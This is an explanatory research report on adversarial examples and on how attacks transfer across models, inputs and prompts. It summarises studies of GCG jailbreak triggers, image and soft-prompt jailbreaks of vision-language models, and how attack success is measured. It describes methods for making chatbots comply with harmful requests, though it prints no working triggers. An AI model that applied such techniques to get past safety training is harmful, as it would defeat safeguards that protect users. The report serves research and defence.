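# Transfer of adversarial examples across prompts and models, and adversarial tests of parameter-efficient tuning

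## The basic concepts of adversarial inputs, transfer and parameter-efficient tuning

An adversarial example is an input built or chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. In the best-known case, an image classifier puts a photograph in the wrong category because of changes too faint for a person to notice. Attacks on chatbots often add a string of odd characters to the end of a request so that the model complies when it would otherwise refuse. An attack transfers when it works on a model, prompt or input other than the one it was made for.

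Parameter-efficient tuning methods adapt a large pretrained model to a task by training a small number of parameters, the numerical values that determine what a model computes, and leaving the rest unchanged. This report covers transfer and parameter-efficient tuning together because both raise the question of whether behaviour fitted under one condition holds under another. An attacker fits an input to one model or prompt and then tries it on a different one, while a developer fits a model to one set of data and then runs it on inputs from somewhere else.

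### Adversarial examples and adversarial test sets

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early known instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradient-based optimisation to produce adversarial examples, a term Szegedy's group coined.

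An optimised perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes against a particular model to raise its error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the standard formula. Take an input x with correct label y, and a model with parameters θ. The loss L is a number that is high when the model's output is wrong, and training consists of pushing it down. The attacker pushes it up, by looking for the change δ that solves

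maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε keeps the change small, and the norm ‖δ‖ defines how its size is measured. Under the max norm (ℓ∞), no single pixel may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), ε limits the length of the whole change, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both the norm and the radius in its definition of robustness, but acknowledges that neither norm perfectly models human perception. A claim that a classifier is "robust" is therefore incomplete without a norm and an ε. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular output and minimises the loss on that output instead.

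The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, approximates in a single step the small change to an image that most raises a model's loss. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and moves every pixel by ε, the largest change allowed, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues favour, takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any change that exceeds the limit back within it. Both methods need the model's weights, which is known as white-box access.

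Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes can be enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size m. If every value shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of values, and even a small colour photograph has over a hundred thousand. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, on digits that people can still read. Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because its shifts are unrelated to the weights and their effects mostly cancel.

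There is no small step from one word to the next, so attacks on text usually rely on a search instead. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG starts with a meaningless string of tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes), uses the gradient to propose replacements, and keeps whichever string makes an affirmative reply to a harmful request most likely. The finished string, called a trigger, is often nonsense to a human reader. The attack limits the number of added tokens, to 20 in these experiments, but uses no norm to keep the new input close to the original.

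An adversarial test set is a fixed, labelled collection of examples that its makers wrote, edited or selected to make models that rely on a known weakness fail. Every model gets the same examples, and the makers need not have used the model under test to produce them, so a set from 2019 can test a model from 2026. An optimised perturbation, by contrast, comes from a search for the worst input for a specific model near a given input. A model can therefore score perfectly on an adversarial test set and still fail on a perturbation that an attacker computes against it.

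### Transfer across models, inputs and prompts

In transfer across models, the attacker builds the example on a source model, then tries it on a target model. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) gives formal conditions. The example transfers if f_S(x′) ≠ f_S(x) and f_T(x′) ≠ f_T(x), where x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, and f_S and f_T are the labels that the source and target models assign. Targeted transfer also requires that f_T(x′) = f_S(x′), so that both models make the same mistake, which is much harder to achieve. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) count only images that both models originally classified correctly, which keeps the target's ordinary errors from being counted as successful attacks.

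This kind of transfer matters for security because attackers seldom have the weights of the system they target. NIST describes the usual workaround, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, builds adversarial examples using white-box access to it, and submits them to the target. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that classifiers with different architectures, or trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) extends the term to transfer between learning techniques, such as support vector machines and neural networks, and between tasks, such as image segmentation and object detection.

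In transfer across inputs, the attacker applies the same perturbation to new inputs to the same model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose work NIST summarises, computed a single "universal" perturbation from a sample of images and found that it caused errors on most other images. The counterpart in text is a trigger that an attacker optimises on one list of harmful requests and then attaches to others.

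Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, added transfer across prompts. They studied vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction, so one model can caption a picture, classify it or answer questions about it. An attacker computes a perturbation of the image using a particular question. The attack transfers across prompts if the perturbed image still misleads the model when the user asks something else. In the targeted version, the attacker tries to make the model return a chosen text, such as "unknown", whatever the question.

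### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the intended failure. The definition of failure depends on the attack. Luo and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the output exactly matches the chosen text, and a non-targeted attack as successful if the output differs at all from the one for the clean image. For harmful requests to a chatbot, a judge (a person, a set of rules or another model) decides whether the reply was harmful.

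The raw rate of harmful replies under attack includes replies the model would have given anyway. Meade and colleagues found that, with no trigger attached, Koala-7B, a chatbot from 2023, gave harmful replies to 32% of requests from a set called AdvBench, and Llama2-7B-Chat gave none. Suppose a trigger brought both models to 40%. It would have added 8 percentage points for Koala and 40 for Llama2. Meade and colleagues therefore report the rate with the trigger minus the rate without it, and set negative differences to zero. This last step makes the average for a useless trigger slightly too high, because chance results above the baseline still count while those below it become zero.

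Baseline success rates, measured without an adversarial attack, can be surprisingly high. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, cite an evaluation by Chu and colleagues in which between 31% and 52% of 160 "harmful" prompts succeeded with no attack, depending on the model. This was partly because some prompts asked for things that the companies' policies do not forbid, such as tips for using adult dating apps. The same effect occurs with images. Ozbulak and colleagues took 19,025 photographs that seven classifiers all labelled correctly and applied ordinary noise or a change of contrast, within the same bound they allowed their attacks. At least one classifier changed its answer for 9,615 of the photographs. The bound was generous, at 38 steps on a scale of 255, and only one of the seven classifiers had to change its answer, so the figure overstates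 the fragility of any single model. It is still a good reason to test ordinary noise alongside every non-targeted attack.

The baseline must also get the same number of tries as the attack. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on one attempt, it succeeds at least once in K attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the number of samples per prompt in one published jailbreak, this probability is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Chu's unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random, and for 83% of the prompts at least one reply was judged a success. The best jailbreak in Chu's study had scored 88% on that model, also by the best of about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but subtracting a one-try baseline from a fifty-try attack would have attributed to the jailbreak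 an effect that comes mostly from repetition.

Subtracting the success rate measured without the attack from the rate measured with it does not correct the judge's errors. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and u the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The measured rate then averages tα + u(1 − α). If t and u are the same with and without the attack, the difference between the two measured rates is (t − u) times the true difference, which is too small but has the right sign. If t or u changes with the attack, even the sign may be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues think this could happen with nonsense triggers, which may provoke rambling replies that judges mistake for compliance.

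### Full fine-tuning and its cheaper alternatives

Full fine-tuning continues training all of a pretrained model's weights on data for the task. This produces a complete new copy of the model for every task, which takes a lot of compute to train and a lot of space to store when the model has billions of weights. Parameter-efficient methods freeze the pretrained weights and train a small set of additional parameters, and they differ mainly in where they put those parameters. Cho, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, tried adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning with trainable parameters equal to 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of the model's own.

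Adapters are small neural modules inside each layer of the network. An adapter usually takes the vector produced by one part of the layer, reduces it to a few dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to the original size and adds it to the original vector.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, attaches its parameters to the weight matrices themselves. A matrix W with d rows and k columns stays frozen, and the model computes with W + BA in its place, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only B and A. The number r, the rank, is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 the arithmetic is as follows:

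- W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights.
- At rank 8, B has 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 parameters and A has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768, together 65,536.
- The trainable share is 65,536 / 16,777,216, about 0.39%, or one part in 256.

The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so LoRA can change every entry of W, but it cannot change them all independently because BA has a rank of at most 8. After training, the developer can add BA to W, and the resulting model has the same shape and speed as the original. An ordinary adapter does not allow this because its nonlinear step cannot be merged into a matrix.

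A language model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. A soft prompt is a short sequence of trainable vectors placed in front of these embeddings, outside the model's layers. The vectors need not correspond to any words. Twenty of them in a model with embeddings of length 4,096 make 81,920 trainable parameters in total. Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors at every layer, in front of the hidden representations that the layer's attention mechanism reads, so they act on the later layers directly. Soft prompts and adversarial triggers are both sequences optimised against a frozen model and attached to its input, but a trigger of the kind described above must consist of real tokens and is meant to produce an output the developer does not want.

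### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and test, but the rule connecting inputs to labels, p(y | x), stays the same.

A standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tuned models on MNLI or RTE, two general collections of sentence pairs. They measured in-distribution performance on held-out pairs from the same collection, and out-of-distribution performance on part of HANS, an adversarial test set of pairs that share most of their words. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not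 follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer". "Follows from" means the same thing as it did in training, but pairs with so much overlap and no entailment are rare in the training data, where shared words usually go with entailment (a spurious correlation). A model that has learned to count shared words will therefore do well on MNLI but badly on these HANS pairs.

Perturbed images are also a case of covariate shift, if the change is too small to alter the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues describe them as points of low probability under the data distribution. They differ from HANS examples in that an attacker finds them by searching for inputs that one particular model misclassifies.

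"Out-of-distribution robustness" has a second meaning in the literature. Cho and colleagues trained models to sort users' requests into known intents, 150 of them in one dataset, and then gave them requests that matched none. Since these requests had no correct label, the researchers measured whether the model's confidence separated them from familiar requests, rather than measuring accuracy. A model may do well on this test and still mislabel the HANS pair about the judge and the lawyer.

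## Why some attacks carry over between models and others do not

Optimised perturbations often transfer between image classifiers. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites tests by Liu and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which non-targeted attacks transferred much more readily than targeted ones. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that text strings optimised on open language models also worked on commercial chatbots, though Meade and colleagues dispute how general that result is. In 2024 two groups tested whether images optimised against one vision-language model would work on others and found almost no transfer, although the earlier results had given good reason to expect it.

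Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested image attacks on more than 40 open models. Most came from the Prismatic suite, whose models each join a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model through a small connector network. The researchers optimised images to make a model answer harmful requests, and used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score the answers. When they attacked 30 models one at a time, the image always succeeded on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Optimising against several models at once often improves transfer between classifiers, so the researchers also tried three sets of eight source models. Each image worked on all eight of its source models and on none of the others.

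*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) studied a different design. Its source model, Chameleon-7B, converts an image into tokens and processes them together with the text tokens. The study tested the optimised images with 80 harmful requests on two target models, the larger Chameleon-30B and LLaVA-1.6, which has a separate image encoder. The attack success rate was zero on Chameleon-30B and 10.0% on LLaVA, where 8.8% of requests succeeded with no attack, a difference of one request. Text strings made with GCG reached 41.3% on LLaVA in the best of three versions, but another version scored 7.5%, below the rate with no attack.

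The Chameleon-30B result is weak evidence about images in particular, because that model refused 98.8% of the requests with no attack and the best text string reached only 6.3%. Converting an image to tokens also blocks the gradient, so Rando and colleagues optimised the images through a smooth approximation of that step, and they tried two versions. When they tested single-request images on the source model with the approximation removed, success fell from 70.0% to zero for one version and from 71.3% to 47.5% for the other. Only the second kind of image therefore offers a meaningful test of transfer, and those images did no better on LLaVA or Chameleon-30B.

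### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

The older explanations of transfer concern classifiers. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gives a geometric explanation. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface that separates inputs it labels differently. If two models' boundaries are close together, a perturbation that moves an input well past one boundary will probably move it past the other.

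They began by counting the independent directions of attack around an input. Let g be the gradient of the loss at that input. A perturbation r raises the loss by about r·g, so the most efficient attack points along g, but other directions also work if the attacker may use a longer perturbation than the minimum. Suppose a perturbation succeeds whenever the cosine of its angle with g is at least α. The squared cosines between g and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of those directions can succeed, or as many as the input has dimensions if that is fewer. If the attacker's budget is five times the minimum, α can be 1/5, and up to 25 perpendicular directions can succeed.

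Tramèr and colleagues attacked a fully connected network trained on MNIST handwritten digits and tested the adversarial examples on a deeper one. With perturbations of Euclidean length up to 5, they found on average 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the source model, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. Fewer directions transferred between two convolutional networks, where 15.18 fooled the source and 2.24 fooled the target, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

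They also measured the boundaries directly. Moving from a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached the source network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation of length 5 easily crosses both boundaries. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to a model's training data, widened the gap to 0.63, still too little to stop the transfer. These distances come from small images of digits and a perturbation about three times as long as it needed to be, so they explain transfer best when the attacker can use a larger perturbation than necessary.

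Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which transfer fails. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can use products of pixel values, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two central pixels in every image so that their values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, but a linear model cannot compute a product. Both models were still easy to fool after training on these images. Changing the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic model, and an ordinary perturbation fooled the linear one, but neither attack worked on the other model. Two accurate classifiers for the same task can therefore both be vulnerable without sharing weaknesses, if they rely on different features.

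### Fragile features in the training data

Independently trained models would have to learn similar boundaries for a reason, and Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, located that reason in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

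E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature is useful but non-robust if it helps a classifier predict the correct label but a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong one. An example would be a faint texture that is common in photographs of cats and that a small perturbation can erase or imitate. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not a person can see it. Two classifiers trained on similar data therefore tend to learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will mislead both.

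To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, perturbed the image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and stored it under the new label. A picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On a restricted version of ImageNet, its accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. The new classifier could only have learned to do this from the perturbations, since the visible content of the training images was unrelated to their labels.

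The perturbations might add a trace of the new class's visible features, and Goh, in a reply that Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that a classifier could get a small amount of accuracy from such traces. A second version of the experiment controls for this by moving every image of one class to the same new class, instead of picking classes at random, so that all dogs, say, became cats. Visible dog features then predicted "cat" in training, and a classifier that used them would get ordinary photographs of dogs wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet.

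The evidence that these features cause transfer is weaker. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, made with a network called ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on ordinary photographs after this training, the more often adversarial examples from ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. This pattern fits their explanation, but it has only five data points, and an architecture might do well on both measures for some other reason. Earlier, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined how transfer is affected by architecture, capacity, test accuracy, and how smoothly the loss varies near the input.

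Some adversarial examples do not come from fragile features in the data. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and that training on them did not produce a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning attacks that exploit blind spots in one set of weights rather than adding or removing features of the data. On this view, an attack should transfer if it uses features that both models learned from the data, but not if it exploits an accident of one model's training.

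### Data-space and representation-space attacks

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) responds directly to the failures with vision-language models. (Schaeffer is an author of both papers.) It distinguishes data-space attacks, which change the raw input, such as pixels or words, from representation-space attacks, which change a model's internal vectors directly and so require access to its inner workings. All image classifiers with the same input format read the same pixel in the same position. Internal vectors have no common format, because each network develops its own during training.

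They make the argument exact with a simple model. A network first turns an input x into a vector φ(x) with H entries, its representation, and then takes a weighted sum of those entries:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

Now take a second network whose representation is φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is any invertible matrix, and whose weights are w̃ = Qᵀw. The matrix cancels, so both networks give the same output for every input:

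f̃(x) = (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x) = f(x)

A data-space attack replaces x with x + δ. Because the two networks agree on every input, they also agree on this one, and the attack does exactly the same harm to both. A representation-space attack adds δ to the representation instead. The first network's output then changes by w·δ. For the second network,

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = w·φ(x) + w·(Qδ)

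so its output changes by w·(Qδ). The two changes are equal for every possible δ only if Qᵀw = w, meaning that both networks weight their entries identically. A single δ can do equal harm under the weaker condition w·(Qδ) = w·δ, although there is usually no reason for that to hold either.

Suppose two networks each use two entries to store how furry and how large an animal is. The first network stores furriness in entry one and size in entry two, with weights 5 and 1. The second reverses the order, with weights 1 and 5, so the two networks give the same output for every input. But adding 1 to entry one raises the first network's output by 5 and the second's by only 1, because that entry stores furriness in the first network and size in the second.

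Gupta and colleagues then ask how much of an attack survives if Q is a random rotation or reflection. With a limit ε on the length of δ, the best attack on the first network points along w and changes its output by ε‖w‖. The share of this change that reaches the second network is

R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and a randomly rotated copy of w. In many dimensions two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so R is close to zero. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and when it is negative the attack pushes the second network's output the opposite way. The average of |R| is approximately √(2/(πH)). For H = 4,096, a common width for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this gives √(2/12,868), or about 0.012. On average, the attack retains a little over 1% of its strength.

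By the paper's own formula, the average size of the transferred harm falls as one over the square root of H, although the paper describes the fall as exponential. The chance of strong transfer does fall exponentially, since the probability that |R| is at least t is no more than 2exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). Going from 1,024 dimensions to 4,096 halves the average |R|, from about 0.025 to 0.012, but lowers the bound on the probability of retaining at least a tenth of the attack's strength from about 1.2% to fewer than three in a billion. The slower fall in the average matters when an attacker can use much larger perturbations. In this linear model, making a perturbation 80 times longer at 4,096 dimensions would typically recover the lost strength, though half the time it would push in the wrong direction.

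Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not random rotations of one another. Data-space attacks transfer perfectly in their argument because it assumes that the two networks compute the same function, which is only approximately true of separately trained networks. Tramèr's linear and quadratic models had nearly the same accuracy on digits, yet attacks did not transfer between them. The other half of the argument, that representation-space attacks fail to transfer, has a closer counterpart in practice. A network's hidden units can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing its output, and nothing makes two training runs from different random starts arrive at the same order. This reordering is one kind of Q, and it is enough to make a representation-space attack target the wrong units.

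### Tests on classifiers and language models

For the first experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and computed a single perturbation to move all of them to a chosen second class, using one, three, five or seven copies as sources. They computed separate perturbations for the pixels and for the representations at each of four layers. The pixel attacks succeeded on unseen copies about as often as on their sources, or slightly less often. Attacks on the internal layers also succeeded on their sources but mostly failed on unseen copies. Raising the limit on the perturbation's size strengthened the attack on the source model but did not improve transfer, and neither did adding source models.

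In this experiment, an attack aimed at one chosen class transferred through pixels. That bears on a simpler explanation of the original puzzle, which is that targeted attacks might be harder to transfer. Most of the impressive transfer between classifiers is non-targeted, whereas making a vision-language model comply with a request requires a particular kind of output. However, the result is limited to near-twin models, and the perturbations were large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest of the four limits let each pixel move a quarter of the full range.

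Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred a little. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because the copies' representations have not yet diverged much at that depth. If they are right, the boundary between the two kinds of attack is gradual, because a change close to the input behaves partly like a change to the input.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a soft prompt of 80 vectors to make a language model comply with harmful requests, then used it unchanged on other models. This is only possible between models of equal width, so they compared eight models in three groups, with widths of 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120. Each group included models from different developers; the 4,096 group had a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. They attacked every model five times and had GPT-4.1-mini score the replies from 1 to 5. The soft prompts almost always failed on other models, and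 usually did not increase harmful output.

This test has two weaknesses. The soft prompts were unreliable even on the models they were made for, with results that varied widely between runs. For data-space (text) attacks, Gupta and colleagues relied on the 2023 results of Zou and colleagues, who used different models, so the experiment did not compare text and soft prompts on equal terms.

A follow-up experiment is more informative because it varied how similar the models were and kept the attack the same. The researchers fine-tuned one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each of three datasets and saved it every 200 steps up to step 800, which gave 13 models including the original. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on the target as on the source. This held both between models fine-tuned on different data and between stages of the same run.

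Gupta and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between two models' vectors for the same text, which was above 0.9 within the fine-tuned family and below 0.05 for independently developed models. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares which texts each model represents as similar. CKA was above 0.99 within the family but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 among the independent models, so it separated the two groups poorly. The linear model can explain this, because rotating all of a model's vectors leaves CKA unchanged but can reduce the cosine similarity to zero. Two models with a high CKA and a low cosine similarity organise texts in much the same way but in different coordinates, so a soft prompt should fail to transfer between them.

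### Whether images count as data

This is harder to apply to vision-language models. An image is raw input, so by Gupta's definition an attack on its pixels is a data-space attack and should transfer. The paper argues that text is the data for these models, while an image acts more like a change to the model's activations. The encoder and connector turn the image into vectors, which the language model receives alongside its word embeddings, much as it would receive a soft prompt.

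This answer is not enough by itself, because the early layers of a classifier also turn pixels into vectors in that network's own coordinates, yet pixel attacks transfer between classifiers. Separate vision-language models would have to carry out this conversion less consistently than separate classifiers do. Gupta and colleagues looked for that inconsistency by comparing the vectors that pairs of Prismatic models computed for 100 photographs. Just after the connector, no two models had similar representations. At the last layer of the language model, the representations were highly similar again between models built on the same language model.

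They then bypassed the encoder and connector and directly optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These representation-space attacks transferred, whereas attacks on the pixels had not. To predict whether an attack on a vision-language model will transfer, then, it is better to ask whether the target will process the attacked vectors in the same way as the source. Whether the attack acts on raw input or on internal vectors is a poor guide.

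Experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, which predate the theory, support this reading. After attacks failed to transfer between unrelated models, the group tested four nearly identical ones, which started from the same image encoder, language model and connector weights and differed only in how much additional data they had trained on. An image optimised on one model raised the score for harmful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. An attack also became less effective as a single model continued to train. An image made after one pass through the training data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, where the score without an attack was about 30%.

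Some developers train a vision-language model in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector and language model together. Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image optimised on a model trained in one stage did not transfer at all to the two-stage version, even though both started with identical weights. They point out that the first stage amounts to starting the second with a different connector. When they optimised an image against eight close relatives of a target, it transferred almost completely to every target except the two-stage model, where it still had no effect.

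Gupta's text experiment shows that text attacks can transfer between these models even though image attacks do not. The researchers optimised a string of text on two of 16 Prismatic models at a time and tested it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%. They tended to be higher when the target used the same language model as the sources, while the choice of image encoder made little difference. The models received no images, so the test was in effect an attack on their language components, some of which were closely related. It also did not compare text and image attacks under equal constraints.

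Schaeffer and colleagues themselves proposed a rival explanation based on that difference in constraint. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of up to 160,000 has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible values. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels has 256 to the power of 786,432, a number with nearly two million digits. With so much freedom, the optimisation may find a solution that depends on details of the source models' weights and would not be expected to work on other models. This would explain why finding an image that worked on eight models took no more steps than finding one that worked on a single model. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* would call such a result a bug rather than a feature of the data. Classifier attacks also search through many pixels, but they usually limit the size of the perturbation, whereas Rando and colleagues set no limit.

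If excess freedom is to blame, tighter limits on the image should improve transfer between models with unrelated connectors, whereas they should matter little if the cause is misaligned representations. The attacks on internal vectors favour the second explanation, because they succeeded even though those vectors also allow a great deal of freedom. It is harder to tell which explanation fits several published image attacks, listed by Gupta and colleagues, that did transfer between vision-language models. Some altered the meaningful content of the picture, some were designed only to make the output more toxic in general, and some to produce a particular result instead of compliance with any request. Gupta and colleagues do not establish which of these differences was decisive. The failures of 2024 concern one demanding kind of attack, a single image that overrides a model's refusals for every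 request, so they do not show that images in general cannot transfer.

Models like Chameleon are a harder case for the alignment account because they treat image and text tokens alike, so if text is data for such a model, images should be too. Gupta and colleagues did not test this design and only suggest that Chameleon models also represent images too differently from one another. Rando's results don't settle the question, because attacks of any kind so rarely succeeded on Chameleon-30B. This gap matters because, according to Gupta, most of the largest commercial models process images natively in this way, while the experiments that support the alignment account used small open models with a separate encoder.

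### Similarity between models as a predictor

If transfer depends on alignment, measured similarity between models should predict it. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this for text with 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave every model the same 10,329 adversarial prompts, sampled ten replies to each, and had another model judge them. They measured how similar two models were by checking how often both placed the same prompts close together, using 10,000 harmless prompts. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. When the researchers made a source model more similar to its target, transfer increased, which suggests that similarity is a cause of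 transfer.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. They used a fixed collection of prompts that were not optimised against the source model, so their main result concerns weaknesses the models share more than whether an attack fitted to one model works on others.

Their similarity measure also ignores rotation. It depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so two models can match perfectly while using unrelated coordinates. That suits attacks on text, which each model converts into its own coordinates, but the measure would not show whether a soft prompt will work on another model. Huh and colleagues (2024), who developed the neighbour-based measure that Angell later used, argue that models' representations become more alike as the models grow. Gupta and colleagues cite this work to warn that a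 single representation-space attack might eventually fit many models. However, models can converge on this measure without their coordinates converging. Such convergence is a reason to expect more transfer of text attacks between large models, but it is little evidence about whether vectors copied directly from one model into another will work.

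## How far adversarial text transfers between language models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) used GCG to optimise nonsense strings on small open chatbots, and reported that the same strings made GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models comply with harmful requests. In 2024, Meade and colleagues tested transfer on 13 open models and found that it was inconsistent and failed completely on some of them, although many readers of the 2023 paper had concluded that a string made on one model would work on almost any other.

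### The test on 13 open models

Meade and colleagues optimised triggers on three of the sets of models that Zou's group had used: the chatbot Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna together, and both Vicunas with two sizes of another chatbot, Guanaco. They ran the optimisation three times on each set, since one run might be lucky, for up to 24 hours each time. Every run used 25 harmful requests from AdvBench. They then tested each trigger on the other models with the same 25 requests, so that only the model changed, and measured how much the trigger changed the attack success rate.

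Meade and colleagues also changed how success was judged, using Llama-Guard, a separate language model that classifies replies as harmful or harmless. Zou's group had counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I'm sorry". The two methods can give different results when a reply opens agreeably but contains nothing harmful. In one of Meade's examples, the chatbot Starling-7B-β was asked for shoplifting instructions, began as if to comply, and then gave advice on how not to steal.

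Triggers from two of the three source sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the Vicuna-only sets had some effect on Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the mean change was zero. None of these three models gave a harmful reply to the AdvBench requests without a trigger, so a change of zero means that all 225 attempts per model (nine triggers, each tried on 25 requests) failed to produce one. Because the attempts used only nine triggers, they are weaker evidence than 225 independent attempts would be. If a quarter of all such triggers worked on a given model, all nine would still fail about 7.5% of the time. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable triggers, not that none exist.

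Transfer also failed within a model family. Triggers optimised on Llama2-7B-Chat did not work on Llama2-13B-Chat, or vice versa. But the attack was weak even on the source models. Triggers optimised on the 13B model raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of 4 percentage points, which is three successes in 75 attempts. Of three triggers optimised on both Llama2 models together, two got no harmful reply from either. A trigger that fails on its source model is a poor test of transfer, so the Vicuna and Guanaco triggers provide better evidence.

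Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the earlier work, using Zou's phrase-matching judge. On Vicuna-7B, Zou's group had reported 98% success on new requests, and Meade's best trigger reached 93.3%. On Llama2-7B-Chat, the earlier figure was 84%, while Meade's best of three triggers reached 59.7% and the three averaged 38.0%. Meade's group also got results similar to Zou's on four models with 388 requests not used in the optimisation. They confirmed transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but saw little to GPT-4. They therefore accept that some strings work on some other models, but dispute that this happens for most models or in most runs.

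### Preference training and supervised fine-tuning

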